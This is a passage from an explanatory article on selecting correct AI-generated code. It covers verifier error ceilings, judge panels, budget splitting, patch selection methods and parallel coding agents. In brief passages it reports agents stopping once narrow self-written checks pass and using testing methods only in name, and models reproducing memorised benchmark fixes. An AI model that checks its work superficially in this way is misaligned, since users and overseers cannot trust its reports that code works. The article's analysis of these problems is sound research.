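so the verifier affects it only through the ratio f/t. Halving f to 0.05 raises the ceiling to 0.89. If t and f are equal, the ceiling is p, and the verifier adds nothing however many candidates there are. Some model judges come close to that. In a test by Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, coding agents that had to say whether a finished implementation was correct were right 53% of the time.

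The ceiling is also lower when p is lower. With the tests in the example, it would be only 0.33 on a task that the model solves 5% of the time. The verifier's errors therefore limit the benefit of extra candidates soonest on hard tasks, where a user would most want them.

A selector that does more than pick at random can have a success rate above or below a/s. Iyengar shows that if it submits the highest-scoring program, its success rate approaches the share of correct programs among those with the very highest scores. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, selecting by a score that combined several verifiers gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was correct only about 43% of the time, and a single judge call 46% to 49%.

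### How strict the verifier should be

Many verifiers give each program a score, and the user sets the threshold for passing. A higher threshold lowers both t and f. In the table, p is still 0.3 and the error rates are invented. The last column is 1/s, the average number of candidates needed to get one that passes.

| Threshold | t | f | Ceiling | Candidates per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
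| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 6.1 |
| Very strict | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 14.9 |

The very strict threshold requires more than twice as many candidates as the strict one and gives a slightly worse result. Raising the threshold helps only while f falls by a larger factor than t.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out in *ROC-n-reroll* how this trade-off determines how well repeated sampling works. If some threshold accepts a few correct answers and no wrong ones, the ceiling disappears, and a user who keeps sampling gets a correct answer after a finite number of draws on average. A proof checker has such a threshold. Ordinary tests usually don't, because a handful of inputs can't rule out every bug.

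Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with a few candidates don't generally predict results with many. Accuracy with few candidates depends on how the verifier behaves when it accepts nearly everything, while accuracy with many depends on how it behaves when it accepts almost nothing. On one school mathematics question, different verifiers gave similar accuracy with few candidates but widely different accuracy with more. Someone who compares two verifiers on three candidates each may therefore pick the worse one for a pool of a hundred.

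Adding tests can also make a verifier stricter. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut f, the average share of wrong programs that passed, from 8.27% to 2.11%. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.95, that would raise the ceiling from 0.83 to 0.95. The new tests also rejected some correct programs on 134 of 257 problems, but t would have to fall to about a quarter of its old value, as f did, before the ceiling dropped below 0.83. Rejecting correct programs mainly means that the user needs more candidates.

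In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the verifier. They gave Qwen3-8B difficult LiveCodeBench problems and checked its programs with the benchmark's own tests and with artificial verifiers that rejected none, 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong ones. Drawing more programs and filtering them helped mainly when the verifier was strong. The formula predicts this, since even a verifier that rejects 75% of wrong programs and accepts every correct one has a ceiling of only 0.63 when p is 0.3.

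The paper's own method raises p instead. The model writes easier problems related to the target problem, trains on them, and then attempts the target. This raised the average score by 35 points without a verifier. It did almost nothing for problems that the model had solved at most 10% of the time, and it needs a separate training run for every problem.

### Resampling a weak model to match a strong one

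In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the ceiling to argue that a cheap model with many attempts often can't replace an expensive one. Suppose someone with an unlimited budget samples a weak model until a program passes the tests. That program is correct with probability a/s. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than that, no number of attempts by the weak model will match it.

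To measure the ceiling, they used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier, then used the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which programs were actually correct. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from models ranging in strength from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and many weak models had ceilings below GPT-4o's score with a single program.

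One of the false positives came from CodeGen-6B, an early model, on a task to return only the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The call to `int` cuts off decimals, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests contain only whole numbers and don't reveal the error.

Weak tests on some tasks explain most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, less than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The link between a model's skill and its ceiling was stronger on those tasks than overall.

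The argument implies a limit on resampling, but it doesn't rule out a smaller model catching up with a larger one when the gap is modest. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that writes eight candidates per task with a 32-billion-parameter one that writes a single program. The selector could run some of each benchmark's tests, and it chose the passing program to which the model assigned the highest probability.

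| Benchmark | 7 billion parameters, eight candidates | 32 billion parameters, one program |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

On an Nvidia B200 processor, the small model with eight candidates also ran 1.3 to 5.9 times faster and needed less than a quarter of the memory. A model with 3 billion parameters and eight candidates still scored lower than the large model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. The large model would presumably gain from eight candidates too, so this comparison is evidence about saving money and memory, but only weak evidence of the best score either model could reach.

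### When a wrong program is worse than none

In the formula, success never falls as N grows. But more candidates can make the overall outcome worse if submitting a wrong program does more harm than submitting nothing, for example because a hidden bug reaches customers.

On a single task, a program that passes on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first, so if one attempt is worthwhile, so are the rest, ignoring the compute they use. But when a set mixes easy and hard tasks, the easy ones usually pass within an attempt or two, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

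Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with rates they had measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of the tasks are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the user submits the first program that passes. These rates give the following results, as shares of all tasks:

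| Attempt | Tasks still open before it | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts, because a third does more harm than good on average. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the best limit is one. Above about five times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average, so it's better not to use the model.

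The measured results were similar. Stroebl and colleagues replayed 200 stored programs per HumanEval task in random order. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. But for Code Llama, the share of false positives rose only slowly with further attempts, so its best number was much higher when the penalty was low. The best number was often below ten in their data, but this is not a general rule.

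False positives, the programs that passed only the original tests, also followed style instructions less often than correct programs did. This held for every model and all four instructions, which asked for a naming convention, short lines or a comment on every line. Some of the difference may arise because false positives cluster on particular tasks, but a user who relies on weak tests still gets less tidy code.

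### What the argument assumes

Stroebl and colleagues assume that people wrote the tests, that every model faces the same ones, and that the tests never reject a correct program. They removed the tasks that broke the last assumption, 14 from HumanEval and 29 from MBPP. Tests written by a model often reject correct programs, which lowers t and could lower the ceiling further unless f also falls. Stroebl and colleagues also left out methods for making candidates more varied and for revising a program after it passes.

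The ceiling applies to one model with one set of tests, and HumanEval's original tests are few and simple. Stronger tests raise the ceiling, and on some tasks they remove it. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs by three models and found that no wrong programs passed the public tests on most problems, although many passed on a few. On most contest problems, then, the difficulty is generating a correct program.

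### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

Iyengar repeated the HumanEval comparison with 17 models and found a rank correlation of 0.97 between a model's skill and its false-positive rate. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The pattern was the same on MBPP+ and CodeContests.

Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they found more false positives in weaker models. The two papers measure different rates. Iyengar's f is the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 − a/s. As models become more skilled, f can rise while 1 − a/s falls, because strong models write few wrong programs.

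Suppose Vicuna-7B were correct 10% of the time and GPT-4o 87%, and the tests accepted every correct program. In 1,000 attempts each, Vicuna would produce 100 correct programs and about 14 false positives, so 12% of its passing programs would be wrong. GPT-4o would produce 870 correct programs and about 40 false positives, or 4%. (The solve rates are invented, and the false-positive rates are Iyengar's.)

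A weak model's wrong programs often fail on any input, while a strong model's tend to handle the main case and fail on unusual ones that a short test suite also misses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that model judges also had more trouble detecting stronger models' errors in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Checking therefore helps weak models catch up. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 shrank by about three quarters.

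If the verifier gives a score, the user can correct for part of this by setting a separate threshold for each model. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. Only 9 of the 19 did so when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama so that 90% of its correct answers passed, which is what chance would give. Tests that only pass or fail have no threshold to reset. In either case, error rates measured with an older model may be much too low for a newer one.

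### Attempts that fail together

The success formula applies to one task at a time. Tasks differ in difficulty, so you can't simply put a model's average solve rate into it.

Iyengar's clearest example is from mathematics rather than code. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives an average of 61%, mainly because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With as many as 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) reached 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

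Uneven difficulty also lowers the success rate in the earlier calculation. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never, so the average is still 30%. With the same tests (t = 0.95 and f = 0.1), success after five candidates falls from 0.71 to 0.46, and the ceiling falls from 0.80 to 0.47. On the tasks the model never solves, more candidates do harm because they raise the chance that some wrong program passes, from 41% with five candidates to 88% with twenty. The user is then more likely to get a wrong program that looks fine than to learn that nothing passed.

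Failures cluster in the same way in recent coding agents. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, with each chain building up one software project. The agents completed 51% of the chains in one attempt and 71% at least once in eight attempts. If all the chains had been equally hard, eight attempts would have included a success more than 99% of the time.

Different models tend to fail on the same tasks, so adding a second model helps less than it would if their failures were independent. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the attempts between them gained 1.6 points, compared with the five expected if their failures were independent. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, all ten agents failed to complete 16% of the chains on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%.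 With independent failures, less than one chain of either kind would be expected.

The verifier can also fail on the same tasks as the model. *Verification Trap* (2026) added false premises to coding tasks. The models then wrote fewer correct programs, and their tests contained fewer inputs that could expose the error, so the selector missed more of the correct programs that remained. On such tasks, p falls while f rises, which a verifier's average error rate doesn't show.

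### When more judges make the choice worse

Asking several model judges and taking the majority should reduce random errors. It also strengthens any error that most of the judges share.

Suppose that 60% of wrong programs look convincing and fool 75% of judges, while the other 40% fool only 5%. A single judge accepts 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47% of wrong programs. A majority vote among very many judges accepts all of the convincing ones and none of the others, so f, the share of wrong programs accepted, rises to 60%. Suppose also that every judge accepts the same 90% of correct programs, so t, the share of correct programs accepted, stays at 90% under a majority vote. If 40% of the candidates are correct, the ceiling falls from 0.56 with one judge to 0.50 with many.

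A higher f doesn't always lower the ceiling, because t may rise by more. If each correct program instead convinced 60% of judges, a single judge would accept 60% of correct programs and a large majority would accept all of them. The ceiling would then rise from 0.46 to 0.53, although f still went from 47% to 60%. Iyengar gives the exact condition. Writing F₁ and T₁ for the two acceptance rates with one judge, and Fₖ and Tₖ for those with a majority of k, more judges lower the ceiling when

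Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

that is, when voting multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by more than it multiplies the acceptance of correct ones.

Iyengar checked this with stored verdicts from eight model judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.05 and of correct ones by 1.03. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely changed, and actual success changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the extra calls wasted money more than they did harm. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again usually brought the same verdict.

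On GPQA, judging with nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also reports that repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria each improve a model's judgments of long agent runs. The benefit of more judging therefore depends on the task and the judges, so it has to be measured.

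Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers a way to express how much judges repeat one another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. None of these questions involved code, where judges might share fewer errors or more.

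### Dividing a fixed budget

A fixed budget has to cover both generating candidates and checking them. If each program and each judge call uses one unit, 16 units cover eight programs with one call each, four programs with three calls each, or one program with nine calls and six units left over. A stronger model uses more of the budget per program, so it can generate fewer programs.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes this choice from a small pilot:

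1. Take some tasks with known answers and draw perhaps 32 candidates for each from every available model.
2. Record which candidates are correct and which the verifier accepts.
3. Estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often models fail on the same ones, the verifier's error rates, and how often repeated judge calls agree.
4. Use the success formula to predict the result of every affordable combination of models, number of candidates, and number of judge calls or strictness.
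5. Use the best combination on new tasks.

Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the tasks in each collection and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell below the combination that turned out to be best. The "power-law split" is a rule from earlier research that increases the number of candidates faster than the number of judge calls as the budget grows.

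| Approach | CodeContests, public tests | MATH, simulated verifier | GPQA, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Always the strongest model | 0.94 | 12.35 | – |
| Equal mix of all models | 2.33 | 16.73 | – |
| Most accurate model for its cost | 3.74 | 19.81 | – |
| Power-law split | – | 11.95 | 1.20 |
| Always one judge call | – | – | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | – | – | 3.84 |

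The biggest gaps are less impressive than they look. On MATH, always using the strongest model loses about 12 points, largely because some budgets are too small for even one of its answers, and the rule then produces no answer. Anyone with so small a budget would use a cheaper model, as SPLIT does. On CodeContests, the only column with real code and real tests, SPLIT's lead over the strongest model is a third of a point and isn't statistically significant. The case for a pilot is that each fixed rule fails badly on some benchmark, and it's hard to predict which. For example, one judge call per answer was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.

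The best strictness depends on the number of candidates. For patches to real software projects, rejecting everything that a model judge scored below 0.5 cut the success rate with a single patch from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there were no others to use instead. SPLIT used no verifier for one patch, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The version that lets the judge's error rates vary between tasks came within 0.33 points of the best choice, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short. A version with a single pair of error rates did little better than the fixed threshold, falling 2.36 points short. Iyengar's automatic choice between the two versions fell 0.56 points short.

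Ignoring shared failures also made the plans worse. When Iyengar had SPLIT treat errors as independent, its loss on CodeContests rose from 0.62 to 1.46 points.

If the verifier accepts one wrong program in a hundred, a pilot with 100 wrong programs will contain about one false positive, which is too few to estimate f reliably. The pilot tasks also have to resemble the later ones, and a new model needs a new pilot. SPLIT further assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, so near-identical programs could make its results inaccurate. The formula still applies to today's models, but their error rates would differ from those in Iyengar's data, where most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

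When the selector picks at random among passing programs, the user can save some computation without a pilot by stopping at the first program that passes. Generating more candidates after that can't improve the chance of success on that task. On CodeContests, stopping there gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on tasks where nothing had passed yet raised the success rate by about half a percentage point, as much as the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight.

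## Several attempts at changes to whole repositories

A model can generate fifty versions of a short function quickly. Changes to a repository, the folder that holds a whole project's code, usually come from a coding agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools to search files, edit them and run commands. Each candidate is a patch that may have taken the agent an hour to produce.

Anthropic describes one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The agent wrote a script that reproduced the reported bug, edited the source code, reran the script to check the fix, and submitted its patch after 12 steps. Some tasks took more than 100 turns, and on others the agent kept trying until it filled its context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

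The agent tests and revises its own work, so it has already removed many of the errors that a filter would catch. Most of the wrong patches that remain passed the agent's own checks.

The project's existing tests are also of limited use, because they can show that a patch broke something but rarely that it did what the user asked. Suppose `busy_minutes` is part of a calendar program, and a user reports that it miscounts when a short meeting falls inside a long one. The existing tests pass even before the fix because none of them covers that case, so a patch that changes nothing would pass them too. On SWE-bench, the tests that cover the request are hidden from the agent.

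### Ten patches and ten tests

Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, designed a system around repeated attempts from the start. They ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, it works as follows:

1. A small, cheap model reads every Python file outside the test folders and marks the relevant ones. Claude ranks these, and the top files, up to 128,000 tokens, go into the later prompts that need them.
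2. Claude writes a test script that should reproduce the reported problem, runs it on the unchanged code, and revises it for up to eight rounds.
3. Claude writes a patch, runs the script with and without it, and revises the patch, the script or both, again for up to eight rounds.
4. The system carries out steps 2 and 3 ten times in parallel, which gives ten pairs of a patch and a test.
5. It runs all ten tests on all ten patches and keeps the three patches that pass the most tests. Shorter patches win ties.
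6. Claude compares these three. It can write new tests to tell them apart, and it sees how each patch and the unchanged code behave on them before it picks one.

Claude can still revise the test in step 3 because a faulty test may report an error whatever the code does. Such a test looks correct on the unchanged code, and the mistake shows only when a good patch also fails it.

At least one of the ten patches was correct on 69.8% of the tasks. The table shows how many tasks were solved with each method of choosing a patch.

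| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% |
| Claude reads all ten patches | 52.0% |
| Most tests passed | 53.0% |
| Claude reads the three that pass the most tests | 55.6% |
| The same, and Claude can write and run new tests | 57.4% |
| Perfect selector | 69.8% |

The full method recovers a little under half of the possible gain, about as much as the better methods did on short functions. Claude did worse than the tests when judging all ten patches, but better once the tests had narrowed the choice to three.

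The whole run cost $2,292, or about $4.60 per task. Writing the patches took 60% of that, writing the tests 19%, the first reading of the files 15% and the final selection 6%. All ten attempts shared the first reading. Repeating it for each patch would have cost about $3,300, more than everything else together.

The money can pay for more rounds of revision or more attempts. Ehrlich and colleagues found that, after the first few rounds, both gave similar coverage for the same cost. More attempts make it harder to choose among the candidate patches, but a new attempt starts afresh, whereas further rounds don't help once the model has wrongly approved its own patch.

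Ehrlich and colleagues also used the final stage to choose among patches from five systems, their own and the top four on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The best of these systems solved 62.8% of the tasks, and the selected patches solved 66.2%. At least one of the five patches was correct on 80.8% of the tasks, and picking one at random would solve 60.9%, so selection achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain over a random pick. One likely reason is that this version had no vote and started from a single test.

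Claude Opus 5 has since reached 97.0% on the same benchmark. The CodeMonkeys scores are therefore out of date, but its cost breakdown is still the clearest account of how the money is spent.

### Anthropic's parallel attempts

Model developers have used the same approach to report higher scores. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, averaged over ten runs. The reported score rose to 82.0% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest.

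The gain of 4.8 points is about 24 tasks, or a fifth of those that a single attempt failed. The gain came on top of self-checking, because the prompt for the 77.2% result already told the model to write its own tests first and to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, their cost or their coverage, so readers can't work out how much of the possible gain the scoring model recovered, or whether the extra 24 tasks were worth the money.

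### Choosing a patch without running anything

Running a large project's tests on every candidate can take minutes. PatchFusion, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, introduced, runs no tests and calls no model when it chooses. It compares only the text of the patches:

1. Merge identical patches and record how many copies of each there were.
2. Group patches that change the same files and use the same names in their edits. Rank the groups by how many patches they contain, how varied and how similar these are, and how few sets of files they touch.
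3. Pick one patch from the best group, favouring patches with many copies and patches that resemble the rest of the pool. A smaller edit to the same part of the code can replace it if other patches support that edit better.
4. Split the patches into single edits. Keep the edits that several patches share, and drop those that only one contains.

Step 2 measures the overlap between two patches by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items in either. If one patch edits lines containing `env`, `args` and `run`, and another edits lines containing `env`, `run` and `shell`, they share two of four names, so the overlap is 0.5.

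The last step can build a patch that was not in the pool. In one task from Django, a Python framework for websites, the command that opens a database shell gave the shell an empty set of environment variables instead of the user's own. The fix requires changes to two functions, and all six patches in the pool failed because each changed only one of them. Each necessary edit appeared in three patches, so PatchFusion kept both, and the combined patch passed the hidden tests.

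The table shows results on three collections. For SWE-bench Verified, the candidates are patches from six leading systems. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 bugs in languages other than Python, with patches from seven models, and Defects4J has 371 Java bugs with ten patches each.

| How the patch was chosen | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 388 | 212 | 47 |
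| Best single source | 396 | 218 | 62 |
| Most copies | 384 | 217 | 74 |
| Existing tests, then most copies | 392 | 222 | 84 |
| Most similar to the other patches | 403 | 219 | 73 |
| Model judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 396 | 214 | 74 |
| Same model writes a new patch from the candidates | 317 | 183 | 40 |
| PatchFusion | 426 | 236 | 87 |
| Perfect selector | 443 | 263 | – |

On SWE-bench Verified, PatchFusion recovers about 69% of the possible gain over picking a candidate at random, and it takes about three milliseconds per bug. Most of the gain comes from choosing a good candidate. Recombining edits solved five, six and nine more bugs on the three collections.

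Asking a model to merge the candidates was the worst option on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, 96 of DeepSeek's 500 merged patches didn't even fit the code they were meant to change. On 92 tasks, it wrote a new patch that failed although the pool already contained a correct one. (The two counts overlap.)

Tests may still be useful for choosing patches, despite these results. The test-based method in the table came within three bugs of PatchFusion on Defects4J, even though it breaks ties crudely, by counting identical copies. The main comparison also leaves out the obvious combination of discarding patches that break existing tests and then applying PatchFusion.

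The pool for SWE-bench Verified was also unusually good. It came from six separate systems that each solved most of the tasks, so agreement between them was strong evidence that a fix was correct. Some of that agreement may come from memory, since OpenAI found that models could reproduce published fixes from this benchmark. Agreement among ten attempts by one agent at a bug in a private project would probably be weaker evidence, because the agent could misread the bug report the same way each time.

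Even a larger pool of candidates may contain no correct patch, in which case no selector can find one. Iyengar counted 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of 175 submitted systems had solved, though faulty tests may account for some of them.

### Filtering a single attempt

A model judge that works well on many patches can do harm when there is only one. Iyengar's single-patch result, the fall from 32.5% to 25.1%, comes from a 32-billion-parameter agent from R2E-Gym, an open project for training software agents. The data cover 22 attempts at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The judge reads the patches without running them.

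The figures imply that the judge rejected about 23% of the correct patches. Even an excellent judge couldn't have raised the score of a single attempt, because the benchmark gives an empty answer no more credit than a wrong patch. A developer may well prefer no patch to a wrong one, and could respond to a rejection by running the agent again or looking at the code.

Given a right and a wrong patch for the same task, this judge scored the right one higher only about 75% of the time. It was also more lenient on easy tasks, so its results on a mixed set of tasks overstate how well it chooses between patches for one task, which is what matters here.

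### Subagents divide the work

Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run several agents at once on the same task. A main agent starts subagents, gives each a job, and combines their work. Each subagent has its own conversation, but they all edit the same files. The result is a single program, so there are no rival candidates to choose between.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested whether this produces better programs, using two benchmarks in which an agent builds whole programs from scratch. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench asks it to rebuild an existing program from the documentation and a working copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed on 30 randomly drawn tasks from each benchmark.

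| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains range from 1.2 to 4.7 points, and more than half of the largest gain comes from one task where the single agent did very badly. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about seven points on average, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

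The gains were larger on ProgramBench's hard tasks. To find out why, Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs by hand. In every one, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped right after one of its own checks passed, and those checks were often narrow. When it rebuilt a database tool, for example, its tests never connected to a database.

The single agent then received one more sentence of instructions, which required it to list the original program's commands, options and input formats, run each one, record the exact results, and check its own program against them before finishing. On 16 hard tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points, compared with 8.8 for subagents. The extra sentence added 50% to the cost, while subagents added 275%. On a task called atlas, the single agent scored 47% without the extra sentence and 75% with it, and the version with subagents scored 77%.

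A few large improvements, like the one on atlas, account for most of the average gain from the extra sentence. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, against 4.9 for subagents. The sentence also did little for newer models, with an average gain of 0.8 points for GPT-6 Sol and a loss of 1.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which already works for twice as long before it stops. The gain from subagents also shrank with newer models, from 8.8 points to 6.0 and then 2.8.

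The instruction also needs a working copy of the program, which most projects don't have. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, Lyu and colleagues instead told the agent to check every example in the specification, and its score fell on all four.

In runs of many hours, starting again helped for a different reason. Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued the work both in the same conversation and in a series of new ones. The new conversations had higher scores over the first hour in all six comparisons, but both approaches usually ended with about the same score. In one case, the agent in the old conversation spent that first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, while the agents in the new conversations tried the program's options and found other faults.

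Dividing the work also creates new errors. On a compiler task, the main agent added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, but every import line in the language contains such a string. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, so none revealed the mistake.

The study doesn't compare subagents with three separate attempts for the same money. Either could do better, and the result would matter to anyone with a good way of choosing among the attempts.

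### Naming a testing method in the prompt

If one sentence about checking can help, others might too. Dan Luu tested many in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026). Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Rust version of Zstd, a widely used data compression format, under 26 prompt conditions. Most prompts named a method or tool, such as test-driven development (writing the tests before the code), fuzzing (feeding a program random input) or a system for mathematical proofs about programs. One said "Make no mistakes", and one added nothing. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort settings and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

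The prompt with no added instruction did well above average, and no other condition did much better. Test-driven development did poorly, as Luu had predicted. Results were similar on a second task, based on the standard for an email protocol.

Luu attributes this to agents using a method in name but leaving out what makes it useful. When asked to test general properties of the program, they generated mostly invalid random inputs or checked something trivial. When asked for proofs, they mostly proved irrelevant things. One feature of Zstd reads four streams of data, and agents tested it with four identical streams, which can't reveal whether the program has mixed up their order.

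This fits with the subagent study better than it first appears, because the sentence that helped GPT-5.6 Sol described what to run and what to compare, while most of Luu's prompts left that to the agent. Both studies also suggest that test suites are weak because of which inputs the agent tries, as was the case with tests for short functions. A developer who knows of an awkward input would probably get better results by naming it in the prompt than by naming a method.

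### Agents that share their findings

Agents can also work on the same task in parallel and share what they find. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with the same number of agents working independently. The agents in a team had no set roles and posted their results and failures to a shared log. Each was prompted to start with a different approach and to adopt another agent's only if it was clearly better.

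Sharing helps when a task has several stages and the agents can tell when they have completed one. Suppose agent A needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, and agent B needs four and two. Working alone, each finishes after six hours. If they share results, A completes the first stage after one hour, B completes the second two hours later, and the team is done after three. In general, with X_ij for the time agent i needs for stage j,

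independent: min over i of Σⱼ X_ij

team: Σⱼ of the min over i of X_ij

In this model, the team never takes longer than any one agent would alone, because it uses the fastest agent at every stage. But the model assumes that agents can recognise progress and pass it on without overhead.

The largest gains came on tasks with clear scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of the games. Five independent agents solved 2.2%, counting a game as solved if at least one of them solved it, and it took 33 independent agents to match the team. In a test of compressing a program that recognises handwritten digits, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together reduced it to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes.

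Teams need time before the benefits of coordinating outweigh the effort. The compression team trailed for about the first hour. On two of the puzzle games, five agents sharing one agent's budget did worse than that agent alone.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is closer to ordinary software work. It has 89 command-line tasks, and the agent usually can't tell how much progress it has made. A single attempt succeeded 52.5% of the time. A team of two agents succeeded 60.7% of the time, but at least one of two independent attempts succeeded 62.4% of the time. Park and colleagues count the team's shortfall as a failure for communication.

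For a user, the comparison is more favourable to the team, because the team delivers one result and needs no selector. The 62.4% is coverage, and picking one of the two attempts at random would succeed only 52.5% of the time. Independent attempts would beat the team only with a selector that recovered more than about four fifths of the possible gain, and CodeMonkeys recovered half. The experiment had only two team trials and four single ones, so a gap of two points in either direction means little.

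Other studies have found mixed results from letting agents communicate. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four communicating agents were 13% ahead of four independent ones on one optimisation task and slightly behind on another. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes while rewriting a software library but still built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. In one case, an agent had announced its plan, but the other hadn't reread the right note.

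### Whether passing code is acceptable code

All these scores depend on hidden tests, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, consider more than test results. In a March 2026 study, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by AI agents. About nine in ten had passed the hidden tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch.

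Reviewers disagree, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved 68%. METR divided the agents' approval rates by that figure, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

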